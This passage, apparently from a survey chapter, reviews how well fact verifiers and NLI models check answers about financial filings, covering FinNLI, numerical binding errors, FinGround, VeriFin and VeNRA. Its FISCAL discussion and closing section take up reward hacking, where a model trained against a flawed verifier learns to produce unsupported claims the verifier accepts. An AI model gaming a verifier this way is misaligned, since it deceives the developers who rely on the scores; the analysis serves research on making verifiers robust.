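The benchmarks discussed so far draw mostly on news, Wikipedia and conversation. A verifier that checks answers about company accounts judges text unlike most of its training data, and its accuracy usually falls. In a study of this kind of domain shift, *Fact Checking Beyond Training Set*, Karisani and Ji (2024) trained a fact-checking system on political claims and tested it on miscellaneous ones, then did the reverse. Both times it did worse than a system trained and tested on the same kind of claim. The search component ranked evidence less well, and the component that gives verdicts was less accurate even when given the right documents.

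Lower accuracy on financial text doesn't establish that the subject matter is the cause. The text may also differ from the training data in style, or the people who labelled it may have applied a stricter standard.

### What is different about financial text

Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025) built the *PHANTOM* benchmark from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They argue that general benchmarks miss the numerical precision, specialist language and long documents of finance. *FinNLI* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of how NLI models handle financial language, and its examples show some of the difficulties.

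In one sentence, the food distributor Sysco reports that case growth "increased 50 basis points". A reader has to know that a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, and that the growth rate, not sales, rose by half a percentage point. Another sentence gives cash from financing activities over three years as (286.3), 71.1 and (1,686.4) million dollars. The brackets mark outflows, so the sentence entails that the cash flow fluctuated, although it has no word for rising or falling.

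Other inferences depend on knowing how businesses work. If a company has stable cash flow but a shrinking market share and rising costs, a financial analyst would conclude that it is probably under increasing financial pressure. Magomere and colleagues label this inference entailment, but a model that relies on a mention of financial pressure would label it neutral. Earnings calls, in which executives talk to investors, also contain idioms, and words like "that" or "they" that refer to something said earlier.

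### How FinNLI tests this

FinNLI has 21,304 premise-hypothesis pairs. The premises are single sentences from SEC filings, annual reports and earnings calls. For each premise, GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B wrote one hypothesis that should follow from it, one that should contradict it and one that should do neither. To vary the style, the researchers told the model to write as, for instance, a compliance officer or a financial reporter.

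Machine-written hypotheses can contain cues that reveal their labels. Llama used "may" so often in neutral hypotheses that a model could guess the label from that word without reading the premise. The researchers therefore applied *z-filtering*, which discards the premise-hypothesis pairs that contribute most to correlations between such cues and the labels. The cues it covered were single words, word pairs, hypothesis length, word overlap with the premise and the number of financial terms. The filter weakened these cues but did not remove them. The statistic linking "might" to the neutral label fell from 57 to 26, and high word overlap was still associated with entailment.

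Three professionals with finance backgrounds labelled each pair in the test set, and the majority vote determined the label. This left 3,304 valid pairs. The 18,000 pairs for training and development kept the labels intended when they were generated with Llama.

Magomere and colleagues first tested two general NLI models, BART-Large and DeBERTa-v3. On MNLI, the ten-genre dataset by Williams and colleagues, these had accuracies of 89.9% and 91.1%. On FinNLI they fell to 70.9% and 68.3%. The researchers then fine-tuned several models on the financial training pairs and prompted some language models without further training. The table gives macro F1, here averaged over three labels:

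| Model | Preparation | Macro F1 on FinNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Prompted | 78.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | Prompted | 74.7 |
| RoBERTa-Large | Fine-tuned on FinNLI | 74.6 |
| BART-Large | Trained on MNLI, then FinNLI | 74.2 |
| BART-Large | Trained on MNLI | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted | 71.8 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Trained on general NLI data | 69.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Prompted | 34.9 |
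| FinMA-30B | Tuned on financial tasks, prompted | 29.5 |
| FinMA-7B | Tuned on financial tasks, prompted | 23.2 |

The FinMA models, which other researchers had tuned to follow instructions on financial tasks, did worse than guessing. FinMA-7B also scored below Llama-2-7B-chat, which Magomere and colleagues treat as its base model. These low scores probably have little to do with knowledge of finance. In early runs, the FinMA models often answered "positive" or "negative", as if classifying sentiment, so Magomere and colleagues had to restrict them to the three NLI labels. Extra pretraining on filings and earnings calls barely helped a small RoBERTa model, which scored 70.1 after fine-tuning, compared with 69.8 for the ordinary version.

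These models are all old now, and the researchers ran the best one in a compressed 4-bit version. Current models would very likely score higher than 78.6, but there appear to be no published FinNLI scores for them, perhaps because anyone who wants the data has to email the researchers.

### Plausible additions that the model accepts

The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, erred mostly towards entailment. It labelled 404 of the 995 neutral pairs as entailment, but only 89 of the 1,361 entailed pairs as neutral. With the labels reduced to supported and unsupported, it accepted 92% of supported claims and 22% of unsupported ones.

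In a typical case, the premise is that a company's general partner will be "economically prudent", and the hypothesis is that the partner will prioritise cost-effective decisions to secure the company's long-term finances. This is plausible, but prudence covers many kinds of behaviour and the premise doesn't specify which will have priority. Such hypotheses are hard to separate from acceptable inferences, since the analyst who infers financial pressure from falling market share also adds something the text doesn't state.

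Magomere and colleagues reviewed 60 of the model's 683 errors by hand. Of these, 26% relied on an assumption that was not in the premise, and 16% came from a lack of financial knowledge, such as the meaning of a term or a standard procedure. Wordplay and similar constructions accounted for 8% and mathematics for 6%. The remaining 44% were ambiguous, half because the wording allowed several readings and half because the pair lacked necessary context.

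The figure for mathematics represents about four pairs and is weak evidence of how well models handle numbers in accounts. Before writing any hypotheses, the researchers removed tables and any sentence in which more than 60% of the characters were digits. Every premise was also a single sentence, so no pair required a calculation from figures in different parts of a filing.

### How much of the drop comes from finance

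Magomere and colleagues attribute the drop from MNLI to FinNLI to domain shift. Finance probably accounts for some of it, but similar drops occur between non-financial datasets. Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, trained a 770-million-parameter model on MNLI. It scored 90.8% on MNLI but only 63.6% on WANLI, a general dataset that people and a language model produced together to imitate difficult examples. RoBERTa-Large also reaches about the same accuracy on WANLI and FinNLI, 75.4%, when it is fine-tuned on the dataset it is tested on.

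The choice of test pairs also lowered the scores. The researchers ran an older NLI model on the candidate pairs and deliberately included both pairs where its prediction matched the intended label and pairs where it did not. Annotators later changed the intended label for 14% of the matching pairs and 47% of the others. They changed about 31% overall, which implies that the test set contains roughly equal numbers of each. In the filtered data as a whole, the model's predictions differed from only about a fifth of the labels. If the 14% and 47% rates hold throughout that data, the older model's accuracy would be at least 12 points lower on the test set than on a random sample of the same financial pairs. The effect on BART and DeBERTa should be smaller because they were not used to select the pairs, but all three models were trained on MNLI and probably share many mistakes.

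Results also depend on which language model wrote the hypotheses and in what style. BART had a macro F1 of 80.4 on Llama's pairs and 65.2 on GPT-4's, although the premises came from the same kinds of document. It scored 78.3 on hypotheses in the style of a financial textbook and 60.7 on those in the style of social media. If technical language were the main obstacle, one would expect the textbook style to have the lower score.

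Ambiguous pairs explain less of the drop. For 27% of the test set, the annotators disagreed or at least one reported low confidence. Llama 3.1 70B scored 67.2 on these pairs and 82.5 on the rest, so leaving out the ambiguous pairs would raise its score by only about four points.

FinNLI thus shows that a good score on MNLI doesn't carry over to new pairs about finance, but it doesn't show that finance itself causes the loss of around 20 points. A cleaner test would have the same people or models write hypotheses for both financial and general premises, with both sets selected in the same way.

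The same problem of interpretation arises with longer financial documents. *FinReflectKG* (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested verifiers on 755 answers to questions about 10-K filings, the annual reports that US companies submit to the SEC. Human reviewers had judged 242 of the answers unsupported. An NLI model from the DeBERTa family received the filing text as the premise and the question and answer together as the hypothesis. It labelled 98% of the answers supported and caught only 13 of the unsupported ones. Its F1 score was still 0.81, the same as if it had labelled every answer supported.

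Kumar and colleagues also report the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 0 for verdicts unrelated to the labels and 1 for perfect ones. The NLI model scored 0.18, compared with 0.51 for the best LLM judge and 0.44 for a classifier trained specifically to detect unsupported answers. Since the classifier did much better on the same filings, at least part of the NLI model's failure probably came from using it on a task unlike its training, with long premises and hypotheses that contain a question. The labels are also imperfect, because only one reviewer judged each answer and the rules also rejected answers for a missing unit or for an error in a separate database entry that the NLI model did not see in this test.

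### Retraining on broader data

The simplest remedy is more training on financial text, but FinNLI's training set recovered little accuracy. It raised BART's macro F1 from 72.1 to 74.2. RoBERTa-Large did slightly better overall, at 74.6, but it scored 77.5 on GPT-4's pairs and only 71.9 on Llama's. BART had scored 80.4 on Llama's pairs without any financial training.

Wrong labels in the training data may be part of the reason. If the annotators had checked the training pairs and changed labels at the same rates as in the test set, about a fifth of the training labels would have changed. One of the worked examples in the prompt for Llama was also mislabelled. It gave management fees of $535,000 for 2014 and $606,000 for 2013, but labelled as a contradiction the statement that the 2014 fees were lower.

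Hosseini and colleagues had earlier tried to make NLI models more robust to new kinds of text. Their dataset, GNLI, has 685,000 synthetic pairs from 38 kinds of text, including legal documents, recipes, medical text and song lyrics, but not company accounts. One language model wrote the premises, and another, trained for the task on MNLI, wrote the hypotheses and labels. Three of the researchers checked 500 pairs, and the generated label matched the majority's label in about 80% of them.

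They then trained models of three sizes and tested them on the 11 datasets in *TRUE*, none of which had contributed training examples. The smallest model, with 60 million parameters, had an average AUC of 72.1 after training on GNLI, compared with 63.5 after training on MNLI. The scores were 84.7 and 77.8 for the 770-million-parameter model, and 85.8 and 82.8 for the 11-billion-parameter model. Varied training data therefore helped small models most. The largest model scored higher, 88.1, after training on machine-written news summaries labelled for factual consistency, so training on the task itself helped it more than varied data did. Hosseini and colleagues did not test any of the models on financial text.

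### Retraining on financial claims

Retraining can produce large gains when the training and test data are very similar. In *Natural Language Inference as a Judge*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had three small language models assess 100 credit applicants and explain their decisions. They labelled 1,872 statements from the explanations, 72 of which were factually wrong. A general DeBERTa model found these errors with an F1 of 0.28, which rose to 0.82 after fine-tuning. The training and test statements came from the same 100 cases and the same three models, so the result is good evidence for retraining a verifier on examples from the system it will check, but it doesn't show that the improvement would carry over to another lender or to company filings.

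Models trained on synthetic financial data can also learn shortcuts, such as judging an answer by its length. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers from PHANTOM, each with one supported and one unsupported answer to the same question. The unsupported answers averaged 76.5 words and the supported ones 35. No unsupported answer had fewer than 28 words, whereas at least half of the supported ones did. A program that passed every answer below 28 words and flagged the rest would therefore have a balanced accuracy of at least 75% from length alone. Chen and colleagues note that fine-tuning on data of this kind substantially improves detection, but some of that improvement could come from learning to use length. Their own detector, an LLM judge, reached 95.6% on a new set of examples, but it had access to the correct answer, which a verifier in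 use would not have.

Sharma, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *FISCAL*, made the most direct attempt to adapt an existing verifier to finance. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck on synthetic claims about numbers. The source documents were passages from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings with the evidence for each answer. One language model extracted numerical claims from the passages, and two others kept only the claims that stated a single fact.

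The researchers then varied these examples in six ways. To make supported examples, they paraphrased the claim or shortened the document to the relevant details. To make unsupported ones, they kept the claim and changed the document by deleting the evidence, altering a value, moving a figure to another year or company, or inserting a conflicting statement. Two LLM judges checked every example, and the researchers kept only those on which both agreed. This produced 14,304 training examples and 1,784 test examples, none of them labelled by a person.

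Some of the changes look artificial. In one test document, a Lockheed Martin balance sheet lists retained earnings of $21,636 million for 2020, and a sentence inserted in the middle of the table mentions a "subsequent audit adjustment" to $21,500 million. A verifier can learn to detect sentences that don't belong in a balance sheet, but real errors in answers about filings rarely come with such sentences.

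The retrained model, MiniCheck-FISCAL, answers "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" serves as its score. Sharma and colleagues tested it on their own data and on two financial datasets from other groups, FinDVer and Fin-Fact. They report precision, recall and accuracy, from which one can calculate how often each model accepted unsupported claims:

| Test set | Model | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Accuracy |
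|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISCAL's own | MiniCheck-7B | 58.2% | 14.8% | 71.7% |
| FISCAL's own | MiniCheck-FISCAL | 85.0% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| FinDVer | MiniCheck-7B | 45.6% | 7.2% | 69.2% |
| FinDVer | MiniCheck-FISCAL | 58.4% | 7.2% | 75.6% |
| Fin-Fact | MiniCheck-7B | 38.6% | about 10% | 58.6% |
| Fin-Fact | MiniCheck-FISCAL | 47.4% | about 12% | 62.6% |

Accuracy rose by 15 points on FISCAL's own test set, but by only 6.4 on FinDVer and 4.0 on Fin-Fact. The smaller gains better indicate how the model would do on other data, because FISCAL's test set contains the same six kinds of change as the training data. On FinDVer, the retrained model came close to GPT-4o (78.5%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (80.5%), two much larger models from 2024.

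Before retraining, MiniCheck's main fault on financial text was that it rejected too many supported claims. For example, it rejected a correct claim about Pfizer's short-term borrowings when the evidence was a balance sheet that had lost its table layout. Retraining corrected some of these mistakes. Most of the benefit may have come from the paraphrases in the training data, since removing them cut the share of supported claims accepted from 85% to 53% on FISCAL's own test set. The drop could also have occurred because the model then saw fewer supported examples.

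A lower threshold alone does not explain the gain on FinDVer, since false acceptances stayed at 7.2%. The retrained model caught some errors the original had missed, such as a claim that insiders owned about 32% of a payments company when the filing said 52%, but it must also have accepted about as many unsupported claims that the original had rejected. A language model trained against MiniCheck-FISCAL would lose reward for fewer correct statements than one trained against the original, but this evidence suggests it would be rewarded for about as many unsupported ones.

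## Errors on numbers in financial answers

Changing one figure can make a sentence false while every other word still matches the source. A verifier that relies on shared wording can easily miss such a change. FinNLI, which leaves out tables, provides little evidence on this weakness.

### Tests that alter a number

*EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) tested nine published NLI models on inferences that involve quantities. On average, the models did no better than always choosing the most common label. The paper also introduced Q-REAS, a system that manipulates quantities symbolically. It beat the best NLI model by 24.2% on numerical reasoning but fell 8.1% short of it on verbal reasoning.

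More recent studies start with a claim that a model has already judged, change a number, and check whether the verdict changes when it should. *NumPert* (2025) does this with pairs of claims and evidence from fact-checking, and treats a large drop in accuracy after the change as a sign that the model is fragile. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) instead inserts errors into whole sets of accounts from the filings of 43 large US companies. The errors include totals that don't add up, figures that disagree between two statements, and values of the wrong magnitude. The model has to decide whether the accounts are consistent.

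*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) gives an example in which changing "3.5%" to "six percent" makes a claim false, but a language model without special training still accepted it. The change affects both the value and the way it is written, so the example doesn't show which caused the error. Even a model fine-tuned on unaltered claims got fewer than 13% of cases right when the alteration reversed the correct verdict. Fine-tuning on six types of alteration raised accuracy on these cases to between 96% and 100%.

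Training can therefore correct the failure, at least for the alterations in the training data. It is less clear how much this helps with ordinary claims, since accuracy did not improve significantly on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims. The main benefit there was more readable verdicts from the fine-tuned model, where the baseline had failed to return one for 37.5% of claims.

### Four kinds of numerical error

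Suppose the food company from the earlier example publishes this table, in millions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 412 | 388 |
| Gross profit | 103 | 93 |
| Operating income | 33 | 28 |

An answer could misstate these figures in at least four ways:

| Error | False claim | Correct figure | Is the claimed number in the table? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Revenue was $418 million in 2025 | $412 million | No |
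| Wrong scale | Revenue was $412 billion in 2025 | $412 million | The digits are, but the table is in millions |
| Binding error | Revenue was $388 million in 2025 | $412 million | Yes, under 2024 |
| Wrong calculation | Gross margin was 27% in 2025 | 25% | No |

Searching the source for the claim's number would catch a number that is slightly wrong. A neural verifier may not, because the two values look alike and the rest of the claim matches the source. The search would not catch a wrong scale unless it also checked the table's heading, which may be missing if the system has split the document.

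A *binding error* attaches a number from the evidence to the wrong company, period, unit or accounting item. For example, in the claim that revenue was $388 million in 2025, the number, item and year are all real but wrongly combined.

The claim about gross margin is a *computational claim*, meaning that its number must be calculated from the evidence. Gross margin is gross profit divided by revenue, and 103 / 412 is 25%. The table contains neither 25% nor 27%, so a verifier that only searched for the number would reject both the correct claim and the false one. To tell them apart, it must find the two inputs and divide.

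### How often answering models make these errors

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FAITH*, measured how often language models get such figures wrong when they have the right tables. They took sentences from the section of an annual report in which management discusses its results, hid one number, and asked a model to restore it from the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences. In a pilot set of 300 hidden numbers from nine companies, financial experts decided which numbers could be recovered and what kind of reasoning each required. Accuracy by kind of reasoning was:

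| Model | Read one cell (212 items) | Compare one item across periods or categories (58) | Combine two items (22) | Combine three or more (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 91.4% | 95.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2% | 93.1% | 81.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 87.9% | 72.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.0% | 36.2% | 31.8% | 0% |

The last column covers only eight items, but the other three columns also show that most models make more errors when they have to calculate. Only 29% of the items required a calculation, but they accounted for more than half of the errors by each of the three strongest models in the table. GPT-4.1, for instance, made about 13 errors on lookups and 18 on calculations.

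A larger set covers 453 companies and 2,406 hidden numbers. Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6% of the numbers correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Zhang and colleagues kept a number only if Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 all judged it recoverable. In the pilot, this rule would have excluded 24 of the 300 numbers that the experts considered recoverable, and those were probably harder than average. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones would very likely make fewer errors.

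Scale errors were common among the weaker models. Llama 3.3 70B often found the right digits but wrote "$150" instead of "$150 million". Correcting these errors alone would have raised its accuracy on the larger set from 37.0% to 57.7%.

Training on financial text can make answers less reliable. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, had a 7-billion-parameter model summarise 240 financial texts. The original model invented a currency amount in 5.4% of the summaries. After training on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, it did so in 82.5%, and adding financial questions and calculation exercises raised this to 90.8%. The same amounts, such as "USD 3.3 billion", appeared in summaries of unrelated texts. The training set was small and mostly synthetic, so the result may not apply to larger financial models. Invented amounts should be easier to detect than binding errors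 because they usually don't occur in the source.

### A different check for each type of claim

In *FinGround*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) built a system that splits an answer into small claims, assigns each to one of six types, and checks each type differently. The last column of the table gives the F1 score for detecting unsupported claims, which reflects both misses and false alarms.

| Type | Example | Check | F1 |
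|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | "Total revenue was $42.3 billion" | Match the value, unit, period and company against a table cell | 88.1 |
| Temporal | "Revenue declined in Q3 2024" | Extract the period and compare it with the source | 92.3 |
| Entity and attribute | "The CFO is Jane Smith" | Match the name to the role | 95.6 |
| Comparative | "Revenue grew 15% year-over-year" | Repeat the arithmetic | 89.7 |
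| Regulatory | "Per SEC Rule 10b-5 requirements" | Look up the rule | 91.8 |
| Computational | "Gross margin was 62.4%" | Reconstruct the formula | 90.2 |

To check a claim that the food company's gross margin was 27% by formula reconstruction, FinGround would choose the gross margin formula from a library of 47 templates, take 103 and 412 from the table, and divide the first by the second. The result is 25%. FinGround allows a difference of only 0.5% for rounding, so it would reject the claim.

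The 0.5% tolerance may be too strict for ordinary language. The food company's revenue grew by 6.19%. If the tolerance is relative to the calculated value, a claim of 6.2% passes but a claim of 6% fails, even though 6% is a good rounding. For a large figure, the same tolerance is fairly loose and would allow a revenue claim to be wrong by about $2 million.

Overall, FinGround detected unsupported claims with an F1 of 91.4, compared with 76.3 for HHEM, a general detector from the company Vectara. HHEM's score rose to 81.7 after Guo, Wu and Yiu adjusted its threshold on 500 financial examples. FinGround's specialised checks explain only part of the remaining gap of about ten points, because its 8-billion-parameter verifier also had 3,200 training examples. The researchers estimate that the gap would shrink to about five points with equal data, but they extrapolated this from a few measurements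 rather than training HHEM on the larger set.

The evidence for formula reconstruction is also mixed. On 200 computational claims, FinGround caught every error, while a general method that splits answers into facts but treats all facts alike caught 57% of them. But these claims may have been unusually easy for FinGround, since its F1 was 98.5 on them and 90.2 on computational claims in the test set overall.

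GPT-4o labelled all the training examples and may have labelled most of the test set. The paper first attributes the test labels to three financial experts, but later treats the score of 91.4 as agreement with GPT-4o and gives a separate score of 90.8 against expert labels on 200 examples. The scores are close, so using GPT-4o's labels probably did not inflate the result by much. But GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 also wrote the answers in the test set, and F1 fell to 88.0 on answers by Llama 3 70B and 87.6 on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The drop was smallest for computational claims, presumably because arithmetic depends less on how an answer is worded.

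### Near misses and false alarms

FinGround caught only 71.4% of near misses, where the stated value was within 5% of the true one, compared with 90.2% of errors overall. The near-miss test had just 50 claims, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 84%. Guo, Wu and Yiu report that stricter numerical thresholds catch 89% of near misses but raise the false-alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points. They recommend that a person check every number when small errors would matter.

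Hedged wording, such as "approximately" or "could potentially", accounted for 52% of false alarms. A reader would usually accept "roughly $410 million" for $412 million, but a check that compares exact values may not. Another 31% involved restated figures, where the filings contain both an original value and a later correction. In these cases, FinGround uses the most recent filing and notes the conflict. This suits users who want the latest figure, but not those asking what the company originally reported.

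The researchers also ran a four-week pilot in which 24 analysts at one financial firm put 1,847 queries to FinGround. They reported a false-alarm rate of 6.1% and a miss rate of 3.8%, based on 27 errors that the analysts noticed and FinGround had not flagged. About 15 of the 27 involved computational claims, often because FinGround had not retrieved the figures needed.

The miss rate is probably an underestimate, because the analysts could report only the errors they noticed, and Guo, Wu and Yiu describe wrong calculations as the hardest errors for people to catch. Twenty of the analysts rated the system at least four out of five for practical acceptability, which suggests that they found it usable. But the pilot had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that they made fewer mistakes with the system.

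### When checking makes an answer worse

After a verifier finds an error, a system may have a language model revise the answer. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that check and revise their own drafts. The failures it found are relevant to any verifier that works mainly by matching text, although it did not test NLI classifiers.

In one worked example, an income statement gives net sales of $4,210.6 million for fiscal 2024 and $3,987.2 million for fiscal 2023. The draft answer makes a binding error by giving the 2023 figure for 2024, and the model checking the draft leaves it unchanged because the figure appears in the statement. In another example, capital expenditure rises from $1,142 million to $1,284 million, and the draft correctly calls this an increase of 12.4%. The model wrongly changes the answer to 11.1% by dividing by the later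 figure instead of the earlier one.

The researchers divided the correct answer to each question into requirements, which are facts that a complete answer must state correctly. They compared drafts with their revisions on three sets of financial questions, using three models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. When the models were given a single general instruction to check and revise the draft, the revisions met 8.1% of the requirements that the drafts had missed and failed 6.7% of those that the drafts had met.

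Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how bad the draft was. Let $m$ be the share of requirements that the draft misses, $f$ the share of missed requirements that a revision recovers, and $d$ the share of correct ones that it damages. The expected change in the share of requirements met is

$$G(m) = mf - (1-m)d$$

The first term is the gain from the missed requirements and the second is the loss from the correct ones. Setting $G(m)$ to zero gives the break-even point:

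$$m^* = \frac{d}{f+d}$$

With $f = 0.081$ and $d = 0.067$, this is about 45%. Suppose an answer has ten requirements. If the draft misses three, checking recovers 0.24 requirements on average and damages 0.47, so the answer gets worse. If it misses six, checking recovers 0.49 and damages 0.27. If the rates of recovery and damage stay fixed, checking becomes less worthwhile as drafts improve, though a stronger model would probably also recover more and damage less.

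The paper's own method, Calibrated Answer Repair (CAR), first estimates how much of the draft is wrong and leaves the draft alone if the estimate is below the break-even point. Otherwise, it chooses a specific check, such as whether a figure belongs to the right year, and points the model to the relevant passage or calculation. It also limits the revision to a short addition or to replacing at most a fifth of the draft. The researchers compared it with several other methods:

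| Method | Missed requirements recovered | Correct requirements damaged | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general check | 8.1% | 6.7% | 1.00 |
| Three checks and a majority vote | 9.8% | 5.5% | 3.00 |
| Separate questions answered from the evidence | 11.7% | 4.8% | 4.00 |
| Claim-by-claim search and minimal edits | 13.8% | 2.4% | 3.58 |
| CAR | 14.6% | 2.1% | 1.54 |

When the researchers applied CAR's repair step to every draft, the break-even point was 40% on FinRank, which tests whether answers rest on the right passages, and 54% on FinQA, which tests calculations. Developers therefore have to measure the two rates on the kind of question their system will answer. On FinQA, one general check slightly lowered the accuracy of all three models. The largest model's accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.7% with that check but rose to 73.0% with CAR. Removing the limit on edits hurt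 CAR more than removing any other part.

These rates depend on another language model's judgements of whether each requirement was met. That model, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with human labels on 91.8% of 400 decisions. The disagreement of about 8% is as large as the recovery and damage rates for general checking, so the exact break-even point is uncertain. The drop in accuracy on FinQA doesn't depend on these judgements, because its correct answers are known numbers.

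### Checking tagged figures with a solver

Another approach is to use calculation instead of judging text wherever a calculation can settle the question. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) does this with a verifier that uses XBRL, the machine-readable format in which US companies tag the figures in their filings. Each tag explicitly links a figure to what it measures, the period it covers and its unit, which are the connections that binding errors get wrong.

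Suppose an answer states Apple's total operating expenses for fiscal 2025. VeriFin checks it as follows:

1. A language model reads the question and proposes the item, period, unit and calculation that the check needs.
2. The system finds the tagged facts that match. Here they are research and development, at $34,550 million, and selling, general and administrative expenses, at $27,601 million.
3. It looks for an accepted formula, either in the question, in the relationships that the company has tagged in its own accounts, in a registry of standard definitions, or in the text of the filing.
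4. Z3, a program that checks whether a set of mathematical constraints can all hold, compares the result of $62,151 million with the answer. The tolerance is half a unit in the last digit that the filing reports.

VeriFin accepts the answer if the figures agree and rejects it if they don't. If it cannot establish a fact or formula, it abstains.

Hall and colleagues tested this on answers from six language models to three sets of questions. In none of the 18 combinations did VeriFin accept an answer known to be wrong. For four of the models, they also had an LLM judge assess the same answers. With answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the judge accepted 456 wrong ones on a single set of 600 questions. The judge did much better on answers from stronger models:

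| Answering model and question set | Correct answers VeriFin accepted | Correct answers VeriFin rejected | VeriFin abstentions | Wrong answers VeriFin accepted | Wrong answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, XBRLFiling (600) | 304 | 63 | 2 | 0 | 87 |
| Qwen3-30B, TAT-DQA (403) | 196 | 73 | 82 | 0 | 44 |
| GPT-5.5, XBRLFiling (600) | 560 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, TAT-DQA (403) | 282 | 28 | 80 | 0 | 31 |
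| GPT-5.5, FinanceBench (67) | 34 | 6 | 20 | 0 | 9 |

An acceptance from VeriFin is thus strong evidence that an answer is right, but a rejection is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. On XBRLFiling, VeriFin rejected all three of GPT-5.5's wrong answers, but also 37 correct ones. Some of these mistaken rejections were due to binding errors by the verifier. In one case, it compared a correct answer for fiscal 2025 with facts for fiscal 2026. VeriFin could also accept a wrong answer if the language model that plans the check misreads the question in the same way as the answering model, though Hall and colleagues did not observe this.

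The test questions also suit VeriFin. Hall and colleagues built XBRLFiling from the same tagged relationships that VeriFin uses to find formulas. Of the 59 metrics in VeriFin's registry, 19 are specific to FinanceBench. For TAT-DQA, they kept only questions with matching tagged filings. VeriFin would probably abstain much more often on arbitrary questions from analysts.

VeriFin does not cover qualitative claims, and Hall and colleagues removed questions that required only qualitative interpretation. VeriFin could check that the food company's revenue rose to $412 million, but not that frozen food drove the growth. It also has to abstain when a figure lacks a usable tag or a calculation has no accepted formula.

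One of the hidden numbers in *FAITH* requires an unusual calculation. A property fund bought a 90% interest in a venture that paid $62.1 million for a shopping centre, and models had to calculate how much the fund paid. The table listed the parent company's ownership as 18.1% and its share of the centre's mortgage as $7.2 million, which implies total debt of about $39.7 million. Subtracting this debt from the price leaves $22.4 million, and 90% of that is the correct answer, $20.2 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 did not subtract the debt and took 90% of the full price. A library of standard ratios is unlikely to contain this formula.

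### Building a ledger from ordinary documents

*Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (Agand, 2026) describes VeNRA, a system that extracts facts from the document itself and stores them in a ledger, so it does not require tagged filings. Each row has a company, metric, value, unit, scale and, where available, period, along with the passage that supports the value. Ordinary software reads the document's tables, and a language model extracts facts from the text.

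To stop the model from inventing facts, VeNRA checks that the quoted passage or its number occurs in the document and that the metric's name shares enough words with the source. These checks rejected 754 of 2,541 proposed facts. To answer a question, another language model writes a short Python program that calculates the result from the ledger.

VeNRA answered 49.1% of test questions correctly, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary retrieval system. The share of answers that were wrong and contained a number with no basis in the evidence fell from 4.1% to 1.2%. These percentages imply a test of 171 questions, so the fall was from seven answers to two. The measure may miss binding errors, such as giving 2024 revenue as the figure for 2025, because the number does have a basis in the evidence. About half of VeNRA's answers were still wrong, so the 1.2% figure is a poor guide to its reliability.

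Agand also trained a 3-billion-parameter verifier to check the answers and the programs behind them. The training data consist of correct answers and copies with deliberate errors. Some copies contain the value from a neighbouring table cell or a wrong input in an otherwise valid calculation. In others, millions become billions, one company is swapped for another, or the year in the question is changed so that the answer no longer fits.

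The main measure is the *flip rate*, the share of pairs in which a verifier accepts the original and rejects the altered copy. A verifier that accepts or rejects everything scores zero. On 46 pairs, the trained verifier scored 91.3%, compared with 80.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 71.7% for Llama 3.3 70B and 8.7% for the small model before training. The comparison favours the trained verifier because it had learned from the same kinds of error, and because most of the other models had to give their verdict in a single token, without reasoning first.

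Changes of scale or company were the hardest errors for nearly every model to detect. Llama 3.3 70B detected 85% of the errors that came from neighbouring cells but none of the changes of scale or company. But there were only about eight pairs with such changes, and it is unclear whether all contained a real error. Agand gives the example of replacing "operating income" with "operating profit", which many readers would treat as equivalent.

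On the full test set, the trained verifier caught 83.6% of errors that had not been inserted deliberately and rejected 18.5% of correct, unaltered answers. It does not check the arithmetic because it is instructed to assume that the Python program calculated correctly. Agand also notes that the ledger can lose the link between a figure and a footnote elsewhere in the filing, and that the search may miss measures that a company defines itself, such as an adjusted profit that excludes certain costs.

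## Theory and experiments in which the true reward is known

A developer who trains a model against a verifier usually sees only the verifier's scores. If they rise, the answers may have improved, or the model may have learned to make errors that the verifier accepts. Telling these apart requires the true reward, which for most text only human labelling can supply. Theorists avoid the need for labelling by assuming error rates for the verifier and calculating what training would favour. Experimenters choose tasks, such as arithmetic, in which a program can compute the correct reward, and then train a model on a deliberately flawed version of that reward.

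### Random errors

Suppose a share $p$ of an answer's claims is supported. The verifier passes supported claims at a rate $t$ and unsupported ones at a rate $f$, and the reward is the share of claims that pass. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = tp + f(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p$$

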